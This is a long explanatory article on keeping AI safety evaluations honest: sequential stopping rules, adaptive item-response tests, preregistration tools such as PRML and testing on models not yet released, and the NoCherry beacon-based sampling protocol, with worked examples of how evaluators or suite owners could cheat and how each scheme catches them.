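With a fixed test length, the evaluator can still stop early in two cases without changing the verdict, whatever the order of the prompts. The evaluator can report a fail at the 30th failure, because the model can no longer finish below 3% of 1,000. If the model would fail 50 of the 1,000 prompts and they run in random order, this happens after about 589 prompts on average. The evaluator can report a pass once the failures so far plus the remaining prompts total 29 or fewer. A model with no failures reaches that point after 971 prompts.

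Saving more than this requires statistics that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops. If evaluators fix the number of prompts in advance, 95% of ordinary 95% confidence intervals will contain the true failure rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this guarantee may not hold when evaluators look at the results to decide when to stop. Each look gives them another chance to stop when the results happen to be misleading.

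A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one after each answer, that all contain the true rate at once with 95% probability. The evaluator can therefore stop at any of them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the inner workings of models, gives a simple construction. After n answers, the interval extends b_n on either side of the observed rate, where

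b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) ) and δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total chance of error the evaluator accepts, such as 0.05, and δ_n is the part of it used at step n. Because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, the parts never add up to more than δ, however long the test runs.

This freedom to stop widens the interval. After 1,000 answers, it extends 9.5 percentage points each way, compared with 4.3 points under the equivalent formula for a length fixed in advance. The simple construction is impractical for a pass mark of 3%, since even a model that never failed would need about 12,800 passes before its upper limit fell below 3%.

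Better methods take advantage of failures being rare. *CELEUS* (2026) builds its intervals from e-processes, running scores that don't tend to rise if the assumption being tested is true. Suppose an evaluator wants to reject the assumption that the model fails at least 3% of the time, and draws prompts independently at random. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and each failure divides it by 3. If the true failure rate is 3% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and declare that the model has passed once the score reaches 20.

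A model with no failures reaches the target score of 20 after 147 prompts, and one that fails 1% of the time needs roughly 325 on average. The evaluator must choose the multipliers and the target beforehand, and can't reset the score to 1 after a bad start, because that would again amount to choosing the best block.

A stopping rule can also end a test with either a pass or a fail. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns how often models make things up, uses a rule that stops sampling once the whole interval for that rate lies on one side of the permitted limit. The evaluator reports a pass if the interval is below the limit and a fail if it is above. Sampling can take a very long time if the true rate is close to the limit, so the plan should state what happens if the prompts run out.

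Some evaluators stop when an estimate is precise enough, whether or not it passes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that plugs into the institute's testing framework, Inspect. It ends a test when the interval around the score, by default a 97% Bayesian interval, becomes narrow enough. In nine trials of about 200 items with ten attempts each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average.

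Pilditch states that the method requires items in random order and observations that are interchangeable within each group. But Inspect does not shuffle items by default. If the failures were at the end of the list, a long run of passes would make the estimate look precise, and optstop would stop the test before reaching the failures.

The trials used a target width of 5 percentage points, which is too wide for the running example because an estimate of 5% give or take 2.5 points does not show whether the rate is below 3%. To guard against missing rare events, the software samples for longer when the estimated score is below 1%. Pilditch designed this safeguard for capability tests, in which a single rare success at a dangerous task may matter. In a refusal test that scores a safe answer as 1, a model that rarely fails has a score near 100%, so the safeguard never switches on. The evaluator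 could fix this by scoring harmful answers as 1 instead.

### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, each answer determines the next item, so nobody can fix the order in advance. Two models may get entirely different prompts. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to six public safety suites in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

They first estimated two numbers for every item from the answers of models tested earlier. Its difficulty, b, is higher if even fairly safe models tend to answer it badly. Its discrimination, a, is higher if it separates safer models from less safe ones sharply. A model with safety level θ then has this chance of giving a safe answer:

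P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The test starts with an estimate of θ = 0. At each step it selects the unused item with the largest value of a²P(1 − P), which measures how much the answer should reveal about θ. It then gives the model that item, updates the estimate and repeats until it has used a set number of items. Among items that discriminate equally well, those with P near 50% are the most informative.

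On each suite where the short test could closely match the full ranking of models, with a rank correlation above 0.90, it needed at least 80% fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed only about six of the 5,694 items, a reduction of 99.9%. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is safe enough.

The raw failure rate also can't be used to set the pass mark, because the test selects items that the model has an even chance of failing. A model that fails 5% of the whole suite might fail nearly half of the items it gets. The evaluator must set the pass mark on θ, or use θ to estimate the score on the full suite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that short adaptive tests can recover both full-suite scores and rankings.

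To make such a test checkable, the evaluator fixes everything that produces the order: the item bank with both numbers for every item, the selection rule, the starting estimate, the method for updating it and the number of items. If the rule makes any random choice, such as how to break ties, the evaluator must fix the random seed too. An auditor with these inputs and a log of the answers can replay the test and check whether the model received the correct item at each step.

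A commitment to the item bank should cover each item's a and b as well as its text. Suppose an item has a = 2 and b = 1. For a model at θ = 1, its information value is 1, so the test is likely to select it. If someone changes b to 5, the value drops to about 0.001 and the item will probably never come up. The effect is the same as deleting the item, although its text still matches the published hash.

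The choice of earlier models also affects which items the test selects. If all of them handled an item safely, the test will rarely select it, because it does little to distinguish between models. A new model with an unusual flaw could fail exactly those items and still get a good score.

Spagliardi and colleagues also offer a simpler alternative. They use the earlier models' answers to choose one informative subset of items and give it to every new model. The savings are nearly as large, at 80% to 99.8%. Because the list doesn't depend on the new model's answers, the suite owner can commit to it in the ordinary way before testing.

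## Locking the pass mark and dataset before the run

Committing to a suite fixes its prompts but not the pass mark. In the running example, a model that fails 5% of the 1,000 prompts misses a pass mark of 3% but meets one of 6%. Someone who reads only the finished report can't tell whether the evaluator chose 6% before or after seeing the result.

Researchers in medicine and psychology address the same problem with preregistration. They record their plan in a dated registry before they collect data, so that readers can compare it with the published analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses Cornell's Food and Brand Lab as an example of what can happen without preregistration. The lab published popular findings about eating habits, but investigators found that it had often reanalysed its data until a significant result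 appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and its director resigned.

Thomas and colleagues point out that preregistration works only if the data doesn't exist yet when the researchers commit to a plan. That is hard to guarantee with AI models, because anyone with access to a model can collect its answers to 1,000 prompts before writing the plan.

### The nine fields of a PRML manifest

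PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open file format for recording, before a test runs, what it has to achieve. Its author, Cüneyt Öztürk, published it in 2026 with a free program called falsify. In *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, posted under the name sk8ordie84, he says he tried to reproduce a coding model's published score of 67% and got 54%. The published material didn't show which version of the test the developer had used, or whether 67% was the best of several runs.

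That post counts eight required fields, but its sample manifest has nine, which is also the number Falsify, Öztürk's company, now gives. For the running example, an evaluator could fill them in like this:

| Field | Value in the example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| version | prml/0.1 | The edition of the format |
| claim_id | A long identifier, partly random | Which claim this is |
| created_at | 2026-10-01T09:00:00Z | When the evaluator says they wrote it |
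| metric | failure_rate | What the evaluator will measure |
| comparator | < | Whether the result must be above or below the pass mark |
| threshold | 0.03 | The pass mark |
| dataset | A name and the SHA-256 hash of the suite file | Which prompts |
| seed | 42 | The starting point for random choices in the run |
| producer | evaluator.example | Who makes the claim |

The dataset hash covers the whole suite file, so it fixes the order of the prompts in the file as well as their wording. If the suite is secret, the owner can keep the salts in the same file.

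A dataset hash, like any commitment, may have no real data behind it. The sample manifest in Öztürk's post names ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but the hash beside it is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, presumably a placeholder. The manifest itself still has a valid hash, and a reader would discover the problem only by hashing the real dataset.

### Turning the manifest into one exact string of bytes

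Two files can contain the same nine values and still have different hashes, for instance if one lists the fields in a different order or has an extra space. An unchanged manifest could then look altered to anyone who checked it with different software. PRML therefore defines a single sequence of bytes for each manifest, called its canonical form, and the program hashes that.

Öztürk first wrote the program in Python and then in JavaScript, Go and Rust, and each new version exposed a gap in his rules. In *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, he reports that Go lists fields in random order by default. The number 0.000001 came out as 1.0e-06 in Python, 1e-6 in JavaScript and 0.000001 in Rust, so the same value produced three different hashes.

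*I implemented PRML in two languages* describes two more cases. JavaScript couldn't store the largest seed the format allows and silently changed it by 385. It also turned a threshold of 1.0 into 1. The second error could easily affect a safety test, since an evaluator who requires a model to refuse every prompt would set the threshold to exactly 1.0.

Falsify now publishes 21 sample manifests with their correct hashes, and all four programs reproduce those hashes. Falsify calls the programs independent in one place, but they all come from the same project, and it acknowledges elsewhere that no independent version exists yet. The project was still correcting the rules on 15 November 2026, almost six months after it froze version 0.2 of the format, but the corrections did not change the published hashes.

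### From lock to verdict

The evaluator in the running example first locks the manifest. The program puts it into canonical form, computes the SHA-256 hash and saves the hash in a small file beside the manifest.

This local copy proves little to an outsider, because an evaluator can edit the manifest and lock it again. The evaluator therefore sends the manifest to Falsify's public registry, which returns a receipt containing a trusted RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a transparency log. An auditor can check the receipt offline without trusting the registry, but does have to trust Sigstore, the open-source software-signing project that provides both the timestamp and the log.

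The registry normally publishes the whole manifest. An evaluator who wants to keep the pass mark private until after the run can publish just the hash and the timestamp. The random part of the claim_id then acts as a salt, which stops a reader from trying likely pass marks until one produces the published hash.

After the run, the evaluator enters the measured failure rate, and the program returns one of three main verdicts. PASS means the manifest is unchanged and the failure rate meets the pass mark. FAIL means the manifest is unchanged but the failure rate misses the pass mark. TAMPERED means the manifest no longer matches its recorded hash. Each verdict has its own numerical code, so a company can have its software automatically block a release unless the verdict is PASS.

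The model in the running example fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts. The verdict depends on what the evaluator does next:

| What the evaluator does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Enters 0.05 | FAIL |
| Changes the threshold from 0.03 to 0.06, then enters 0.05 | TAMPERED |
| Drops 21 of the failed prompts and enters 29/979, or 0.0296 | PASS |
| Runs the test first, then locks a new manifest with a threshold of 0.06 and enters 0.05 | PASS |

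PRML detects the change to the pass mark, which is what Öztürk designed it for. It misses the dropped prompts because the program compares the pass mark with whatever failure rate the evaluator enters, rather than calculating the rate itself. An auditor who had the suite and a log of all the answers could recalculate the rate and find the missing prompts.

Even then, the auditor might not know whether the exclusions broke the plan, since none of the nine fields contains an exclusion rule. The fields also omit the stopping rule and the number of prompts, and the model's name is optional. Falsify has an add-on for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework that also records the model version and the sample size. To rule out all six choices in the first section, an evaluator would need to write the remaining rules in another document and commit to that too.

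PRML has a procedure for honest changes. If the evaluator finds broken prompts after locking the manifest, they can lock a second manifest that contains the hash of the first. Readers can then see both versions and ask why the evaluator made the change.

### Showing that the run came after the plan

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. The evaluator already knew the result, yet the receipt for the new manifest is genuine and every check succeeds. Falsify acknowledges this limit. A receipt shows that the manifest existed by a certain time, but not that the run happened later, that the reported number is true, or that the pass mark was sensible.

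In a funding appeal on Manifund, where donors support individual projects, Öztürk calls the missing link between manifest and run the main remaining technical gap and budgets $13,000 of a $30,000 plan to close it. Falsify already has an add-on for MLflow, a program that records machine learning experiments, which attaches the manifest's hash to each recorded run. This helps honest teams keep track of their tests, but a dishonest evaluator who controls the records could attach the hash later.

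By early November, falsify also had "linkage" commands for starting, finishing and verifying a run. Its list of what a receipt can't show still includes when the run took place. Secure hardware that signs a report of what it ran could provide stronger evidence.

Öztürk also acknowledges that the file format can't stop someone from locking several manifests. One remedy he suggests is having an outside registrar number the claims in sequence.

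### Öztürk's own tests of PRML

Öztürk has a financial interest in PRML. His company, Falsify OÜ, which he incorporated in Estonia in August 2026, offers a fixed-price service that documents whether an AI system met its buyer's acceptance criteria. On Manifund, he reported that he was discussing two pilots worth €3,000 to €7,500 each but hadn't closed a sale.

On 8 May 2026, he also used PRML to lock a public prediction that at least three outside contributors would comment on PRML's next version within two weeks. None did, as he reported in *Lock #2* (2026). Shortly before the deadline, he found that the registry was counting eight different producers of manifests when there were only two. The manifest remained intact, but the software meant to measure the results was wrong, and checking the manifest's hash could not have revealed that.

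Under his current test, Öztürk will stop developing PRML and only maintain it unless one of three things happens by 1 February 2027: an organisation requires a PRML receipt before it accepts an evaluation, a customer pays for work that uses PRML, or a testing framework builds PRML in as an option. The funding page originally set the deadline at 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a framework. On 29 August, Öztürk posted a correction saying he had already made both changes in his internal records. The new test is easier to pass because it allows more time and more ways to succeed.

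PRML has since gained two listings, but neither meets the February test. The body that registers internet file types added it to its list in September, and the OECD included it in a catalogue of AI tools. Falsify notes that neither listing is an endorsement and that developers submit their own tools to the OECD catalogue.

Falsify also presents a larger example of its method, a test of how well Google's SynthID-Text watermark for AI-written text survives attempts to remove it. The project timestamped six pass marks on 11 October 2026 and later reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. It published every output so that others could repeat the scoring. Publishing the four misses is good evidence of honest reporting, but readers still have to take the project's word that the main run began after the timestamp.

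### Planning for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues have a simple way to show that a run came after its plan. The researcher preregisters the plan for an unreleased model, then uses the first suitable model to come out. Nobody outside the company that makes the model can have tried it before the plan was registered.

They were concerned with researchers who use AI models to label data and can adjust the prompt until the model gives the labels they want. To measure this, they chose two tasks in which any effect would be false. In one, a model judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews presumably weren't, since the public had no access to capable chatbots then. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time.

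The team tried 11 setups, which varied the prompt's wording and examples, the randomness of the answers, and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. They counted a setup as "hacked" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

On 25 March 2026, after trying the setups on existing models, the researchers preregistered the data, setups, thresholds and rules for choosing later models. Six eligible models came out over the next two months. The first, Grok 4.20, was used for the main test, and the other five for follow-up results.

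Seven setups produced a false result on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the preregistration, but six of them didn't on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 had only just come out, so the preregistration didn't list it among the earlier models, but this doesn't seem to have made the result look better than it was. With the previous release, GPT 5.3, as the starting point, the published results show five false results, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20.

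Seven setups and one new model make a small experiment. The team also applied the same comparison to all 20 old and new models in order of release:

| Task | Share of all valid results that crossed the threshold | Share of those that crossed it again on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197, or 12% | 6 of 23, or 26% |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184, or 24% | 12 of 44, or 27% |

Thomas and colleagues emphasise that the next model blocked about 73% of the false results in each task. It is more informative to compare the two columns, using totals counted from their published results. In the diary task, a setup that had produced a false result on one model was hardly more likely than any other setup to produce one on the next, so waiting for a new model removed nearly all the advantage of having tuned the setup. In the review task, some of the advantage remained.

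The 27% that survived in the diary task mostly reflects a lenient threshold. With 100 pairs, chance alone could easily produce a result of 53%, and a standard one-sided significance test would require 59%. The team chose 53% so that it could detect small shifts.

The team tested two strategies a researcher might use to beat the method by preregistering the setup that looks easiest to exploit. At least 60% of the false results still disappeared under each strategy. When the team considered one company's models at a time, at least half disappeared, although some comparisons involved very few cases. The method also requires a modest wait. A researcher starting on a random day during the study period would have waited about two weeks on average for the next eligible model.

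This approach would suit an outside evaluator better than a developer. A developer can test its model for months before release, so the release date doesn't show that it made its plan before its run. An outside evaluator with no early access could lock a test suite and pass mark before the release, and readers would know that the evaluator hadn't seen any of the model's answers.

It could also help with model graders. An evaluator can reword a grader's instructions until enough failures turn into passes. If the evaluator has promised to use the first suitable grader released after the preregistration, that tuning will probably be much less useful.

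The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough that a third party could decide whether any new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible model families, setting limits on factors such as price or minimum performance, and stating how to handle unusable answers. Their plan allowed one retry for an unusable answer and excluded any model if more than half of its answers were unusable. Without a precise definition, an evaluator who disliked the first model's results could declare it unsuitable and wait for another.

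### Guidance on preregistration

Several groups now recommend some form of preregistration for AI evaluations. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. According to Öztürk on Manifund, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The guide is voluntary, and NIST took public comments until 31 March.

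*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Two of its ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. Öztürk reports that the protocol calls for a time-stamped preregistration, and that a 48-author paper on auditing frontier AI recommends preregistering evaluation protocols before anyone knows the results.

He describes these proposals and *Evaluation Cards*, a system for reporting AI test results, as independent support for his idea. He says *Evaluation Cards* mentions hashes of private preregistrations. The proposals are slightly less independent than he suggests, because Anka Reuel of Stanford University is an author of both *PREP-Eval* and *Evaluation Cards*. A dated plan is also a much weaker requirement than a PRML receipt, and an evaluator could meet it with an ordinary preregistration website.

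NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guide for outside testers, so an evaluator who follows it must still decide what score counts as a pass.

The idea also extends beyond language models. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, proposes that researchers answer a set of questions before training a predictive model. It cautions that preregistration can't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity). For example, preregistering 1,000 prompts that every model refuses would not make the test harder.

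### How many evaluators preregister

The two available figures suggest that very few do, but both have weaknesses. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its system has a field for a link to a preregistration. The paper reports that 0.0% of the benchmarks had this field filled in, which means none did, because even one link would have rounded to 0.2%.

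This shows only that the system contained no links, and some evaluators may still have preregistered. The field belongs to the *Evaluation Cards* platform, but most of the data comes from other collections that may never have recorded such links. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave many decisions made before a run to outside preregistration systems, because published results rarely mention those decisions. The records were also sparse in general, and a typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the system checks for.

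The other figure comes from Öztürk, who has a commercial reason to find a gap. He read 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme that asks participants to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results. By his count, a reader could work out what separated a good result from a bad one in only three, and just one gave an explicit number. He published his verdict on each document, so others can check the count.

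Öztürk's count measures whether companies published their thresholds, and is only weak evidence of when they chose them. Some of the other 26 may have agreed on a pass mark before testing and kept it private. Some that published a threshold may have chosen it after testing.

### When a signed plan may be enough

One assurance firm told Öztürk that it didn't need PRML, because its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. He calls this the best objection he has received. He concedes that the demand for an extra layer of checking may be narrower than he thought, and says the February test should settle the matter.

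The objection is strong when only the firm and its client rely on the result. Both have a copy of the plan, and neither can change it without the other noticing. A written plan can also include exclusion rules, stopping rules and grading instructions, which PRML's nine fields do not cover.

A plan held only by the firm and the client is weaker proof when a regulator or the public relies on the result. The firm and the client may both want the model to pass, and they could agree to replace the plan after seeing the score. An outsider would then have only their word for the original pass mark.

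They could prevent this without PRML by hashing the signed plan and getting a trusted timestamp for the hash, which would cover every rule in the document. They would mainly lose the automatic verdict, since a person would have to compare the results with the plan. That is little extra work for a safety test that a company runs once before a release. PRML's automatic check is more useful to a team that tests new versions every day and wants its software to block any version that misses the agreed pass mark.

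## Drawing a sample that nobody chose

A PRML manifest records the seed for any random choices in a run, but the evaluator picks that seed, and a reader can't tell how many other seeds the evaluator tried before locking the manifest.

To rule this out, the seed must come from a source that nobody involved controls and appear only after the owner has fixed the list of items. Karamuk and colleagues at the company Forest AI built a protocol, NoCherry, that meets both conditions.

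### Registering the list before the draw

The suite owner salts and hashes every item and puts the hashes in an ordered list. The owner then adds the number of items, the share to reveal, the selection method and the current beacon round number, and digitally signs the list together with these details. Anyone with the owner's public key can check the signature. The SHA-256 hash of the signed content, written h_c, identifies the commitment.

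The owner sends the commitment to several servers at once, each run by a different organisation. Each server records when the commitment arrived, waits for the draw and returns a signed receipt. It receives the text of an item only if the owner reveals it.

The random values come from drand quicknet, a beacon that the League of Entropy operates. It emits a value every three seconds. A network of computers produces each value by jointly signing the round number. A minimum number of computers, called the threshold, must take part, so a smaller group can't compute a value early. Each round has only one valid signature, so no group can choose between several values for the same round.

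If a is the round the owner wrote into the commitment, every server must use round a + 2 for the draw. Let T(a) be the scheduled time of round a, and t the time on the server's clock when the commitment arrived. The server accepts the commitment only if

- T(a) ≤ t + 1 second, and
- T(a + 2) > t + 1 second.

The upper limit stops an owner from naming a round far in the future, which would leave the server waiting. The lower limit matters for security because it ensures the random value doesn't exist yet when the server registers the list.

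Suppose round 500 is due at 12:00:00 and the owner signs one second later. Round 502, due at 12:00:06, will decide the sample. Servers accept the commitment until just before 12:00:05, so the owner has four seconds to reach them all. A server that receives it later must reject it and may not use a different round instead.

Writing the round into the commitment also keeps all the servers on the same round. If each server used the next round after the commitment arrived, a small network delay could put two servers on different rounds. They would draw different samples, and the owner could show whichever looked better.

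### Two ways to select the items

Both methods use HMAC-SHA256, a version of the hash function that takes a key as well as a message. The key is ρ, the beacon value for round a + 2. The share to reveal is π, in parts per million, so 10% is 100,000. Each calculation also includes a fixed label, called a tag, that keeps its outputs separate from those of other steps. The formulas below omit the tag.

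In **per-item mode**, each item gets its own draw. If c_i is the item's salted hash, the server computes

v_i = the first 64 bits of HMAC(ρ, h_c ‖ c_i), read as a number,

and selects the item if v_i is below π × 2^64 / 10^6. At 10%, about one item in ten falls below that line. The size of the sample varies. For a suite of 1,000 items it would usually be between about 80 and 120. This mode suits an owner who adds items to a collection one at a time.

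In **batch mode**, the sample has a fixed size m, which is πn / 10^6 rounded up, where n is the number of items. For the 1,000 prompts, m is 100. The server computes a seed, σ = HMAC(ρ, h_c). It then uses HMAC(σ, 1), HMAC(σ, 2) and so on to pick one of the 1,000 items, then one of the remaining 999, until it has 100. Dividing a 64-bit number by 999 and keeping the remainder would favour some positions very slightly, so the server discards the few numbers that cause the imbalance and draws again.

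Because both calculations use h_c, changing one salt or swapping two items produces an entirely new sample. This prevents two owners who register in the same round from getting the same positions. It also makes it easy for an owner to get another draw, which the main attack on the protocol relies on.

A small problem with per-item mode is that two entries with the same salt and text have the same c_i, so the draw selects both or neither. If an owner padded a suite with 667 copies of one easy prompt under one salt, a single draw would decide whether all of them were selected. An auditor can spot this without opening anything, because the list would contain 667 identical hashes.

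### What an auditor checks

After the draw, the owner publishes the selected items with their salts. The auditor then checks that:

1. the commitment is complete, the owner's signature on it is valid, and its content hashes to h_c;
2. the server's signature on the receipt is valid;
3. the beacon value is authentic for the round named in the receipt;
4. that round is a + 2, and the recorded arrival time is earlier than the round;
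5. repeating the selection with the signed mode and share gives exactly the items in the receipt;
6. the owner's signature on the published sample is valid;
7. the sample belongs to this commitment, and each salt and item hash reproduces an entry in the list;
8. the text of each item matches its hash;
9. no selected item is missing.

Owners may publish extra items but must label them separately. Otherwise an owner could dilute a poor sample with good items and present the mixture as the result of the draw.

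None of these checks needs a connection to a server, so the evidence remains usable even if all the servers shut down.

### From auditing a suite to testing a model

Karamuk and colleagues designed NoCherry to audit the quality of a private benchmark. The owner claims that the secret items are sound, and outsiders check this by reading a random sample. In a safety suite, they might look for ambiguous prompts or scoring rules that accept harmful answers. They would also notice if the owner had padded the suite with easy prompts. If the owner had added 667 to the original 1,000, a 10% sample of 167 prompts would include about 67 of them.

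This kind of audit involves no model, and it uses up the prompts it reveals. But the same draw could choose the prompts for testing a model. Karamuk and colleagues don't describe this use, though they mention a 2026 preprint by Couteau, Melissaris and Paris that uses a lottery or a beacon to derive public sets for auditing a model. The preprint reports no implementation.

For example, the owner could commit to a bank of 10,000 prompts. The developer would fix the model version, and the evaluator would fix the pass mark and the rules for exclusions and crashes. NoCherry's commitment has a free-form field that the owner signs along with everything else, so the hash of the test plan could go there. Round a + 2 would then determine which 1,000 prompts are used. The owner would give them to the evaluator, who would check them against the list and run them. The rest of the bank would stay secret.

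The public would see which 1,000 hashes the beacon selected, but not the prompts behind them. The evaluator would then publish a verdict beside each hash. If the evaluator left out 21 failures, 21 selected hashes would have no verdict, and readers could count those as failures. In batch mode, the evaluator could also run the prompts in the order they were picked.

The model version has to be fixed before the draw, because a developer who saw the selected prompts could tune the model to refuse them. The draw doesn't remove luck. With a sample of only 100 prompts, the model in the running example would still have an 11% chance of passing, but the reporter would get one chance instead of 20.

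### How many bad items a sample catches

Suppose k of the n items in a suite are bad, meaning flawed, fabricated or impossible to open. In batch mode, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

and in per-item mode, where each item has a chance p of selection, it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 10% of the items revealed in batch mode, Karamuk and colleagues calculate these chances:

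| Items in the suite | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |

The size of the suite hardly matters. A random audit is almost certain to draw at least one of fifty bad items, whether they make up half the suite or one item in 200, but it misses a single bad item nine times out of ten. It will therefore probably expose an owner who has rigged many items, but it can easily miss a few planted ones.

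Revealing more items raises the chance of catching a bad one only slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad items among 1,000, the owner would have to reveal about 26% of the suite. If only one item were bad, the owner would have to reveal 95% of the suite for the same chance.

The two modes give nearly the same results except when bad items make up much of a small suite. If half of 100 items are bad and the share to reveal is 1%, batch mode selects one item and catches a bad one half the time. Per-item mode catches a bad item only 39.5% of the time, mainly because it selects no items 37% of the time.

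All these figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad item on seeing it. That is reasonable for a prompt that has no scoring rule, but less safe when the owner knows that the developer has trained on a prompt that looks difficult.

### Drawing again until the sample looks good

The rule about rounds doesn't stop the owner from committing repeatedly. The owner can get another sample by changing the salts, reordering the items or adding a dummy item, and then show only the receipt for a sample that misses the bad items. If each draw catches the owner with probability P, the owner escapes with probability 1 − P^g after g draws.

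| Bad items among 1,000 | Escapes after 1 draw | After 5 draws | After 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.9998 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 | 0.09 |

With ten bad items, a single draw would probably include at least one, but an owner who secretly makes five draws will probably get one that misses them all. With fifty bad items, the owner would need about 150 draws for an even chance of hiding them. That many draws would be easy to make, since the owner can prepare each version in a fraction of a second and all of them can name the same beacon round.

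Repeated draws also make punishment less of a deterrent. At a 10% reveal rate, an owner who weighs only the average gain and loss from hiding one bad item has no reason to cheat if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. If the owner can make five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry addresses this with the **name rule**. A commitment can carry a name made up of the owner's public key, a series title and a number within the series, such as "refusal suite, audit 7". Once a server has accepted a commitment under a name, it refuses any different commitment under that name, even after deleting the original.

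Before the draw, the auditor specifies the name and a set of servers, and later demands receipts from all of them for the same h_c. Suppose there are three servers and two of them secretly help the owner. Those two can sign receipts for any number of versions of audit 7, but the honest server will sign for only one, so only one version can have all three receipts. If two servers are honest and the owner registers a different version with each, no version can get all the receipts, and the owner has no valid audit.

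A dishonest owner can also try to get a new sample. The beacon value is public, so the owner can work out the sample as soon as round a + 2 appears, before the auditor has seen any receipt. If the sample looks bad, the owner can claim that one of the servers didn't respond and ask to start again as audit 8.

After the draw, the auditor should therefore ask each server, rather than the owner, what it holds under the name "audit 7". If any server holds a commitment signed by the owner, that commitment is the audit, and the owner must produce all the receipts and selected items for it or fail. The owner also fails if servers hold two different signed commitments under that name. The auditor may accept a new name only if every server answers and none has the old one. A dishonest server can't frame the owner, because the auditor ignores any entry without the owner's signature.

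This is strict enough that an honest owner whose commitment reached two servers but missed the third by half a second fails the audit and can't retry. Drawing from a later round, such as a + 10, would allow more time and make such failures rarer. The auditor also has to ask before the servers delete the commitments.

### Trials and costs

Karamuk and colleagues tested the timing rules with three servers and the live beacon. They sent each commitment to the servers at staggered times, with up to three seconds between the first and the last.

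When the servers used the next available round, they often assigned the same commitment to two different rounds. This happened in 19 of 60 trials with a gap of one second and in all 60 with a gap of three seconds. It happened in 211 trials in total, and in 208 of those the two rounds selected different items.

The team then ran 630 trials, with 1,890 submissions, under the rule that fixes round a + 2. In 420 of these trials they waited one to six seconds before sending, so the servers rejected many submissions as too late. The servers accepted 807 submissions, all with the correct round.

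Without that delay, servers accepted only 70% of submissions when the owner's software got the current round from a public relay, because the relay was often several seconds behind. They accepted 97% when the software also calculated the round from its own clock and used the later of the two.

How often all three servers accepted matters more for the name rule. They did so in 39 of 70 trials with the relay and 126 of 140 with the clock. All the failures with the clock came when the artificial gap was at least 2.5 seconds. A gap that long should be rare on a good connection, but under the strict rule an honest owner would lose the audit each time it caused a failure.

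The computation required is negligible. On a laptop, with 100,000 items, signing the commitment took 85 milliseconds. Checking a receipt took 119 milliseconds in batch mode and 239 in per-item mode. Checking a revealed sample of 10,000 items took less than half a second. For the suite of 1,000 prompts, the proof for a sample of 100 would add about 29 kilobytes to the prompts.

These results show that the software follows its own rules under controlled conditions. The three servers ran on a local testbed, so the trials didn't measure delays across the internet or clocks that drift apart. The timing trials also used version 0.2.0 of the format, while the cost figures come from version 0.5.0. The two versions have the same timing rules, but nobody has yet used 0.5.0 in production. Karamuk and colleagues sketch arguments for their security claims but don't give full proofs.

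### What the auditor still has to assume

The scheme relies on at least one of the required servers reporting arrival times honestly. If they all collude with the owner, the owner can wait for the beacon value, try new salts until the sample misses the bad items, and have the servers sign a false arrival time. With ten bad items among 1,000, finding such a salt would take about three tries on average. A single receipt wouldn't reveal the fraud. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one honest server is close to assuming what one would like to prove. They suggest adding an external trusted timestamp, which would show that the commitment existed before the draw without relying on the servers' clocks.

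The auditor must also know who the owner is, because the name rule limits only the draws made under one key, and an owner can easily create more keys. An owner with 20 keys can make 20 draws and then present the key that gave the most favourable draw as its own. In the first planned deployment, a video benchmark that several institutions will run together, the organisers will address this administratively by inviting each institution and allowing it one server and one identity.

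The hardest assumption to check is that the owner committed to the right items. If the owner has seen the model's answers and, before committing, drops the 50 prompts the model failed, the beacon will draw a fair sample from only the remaining 950.

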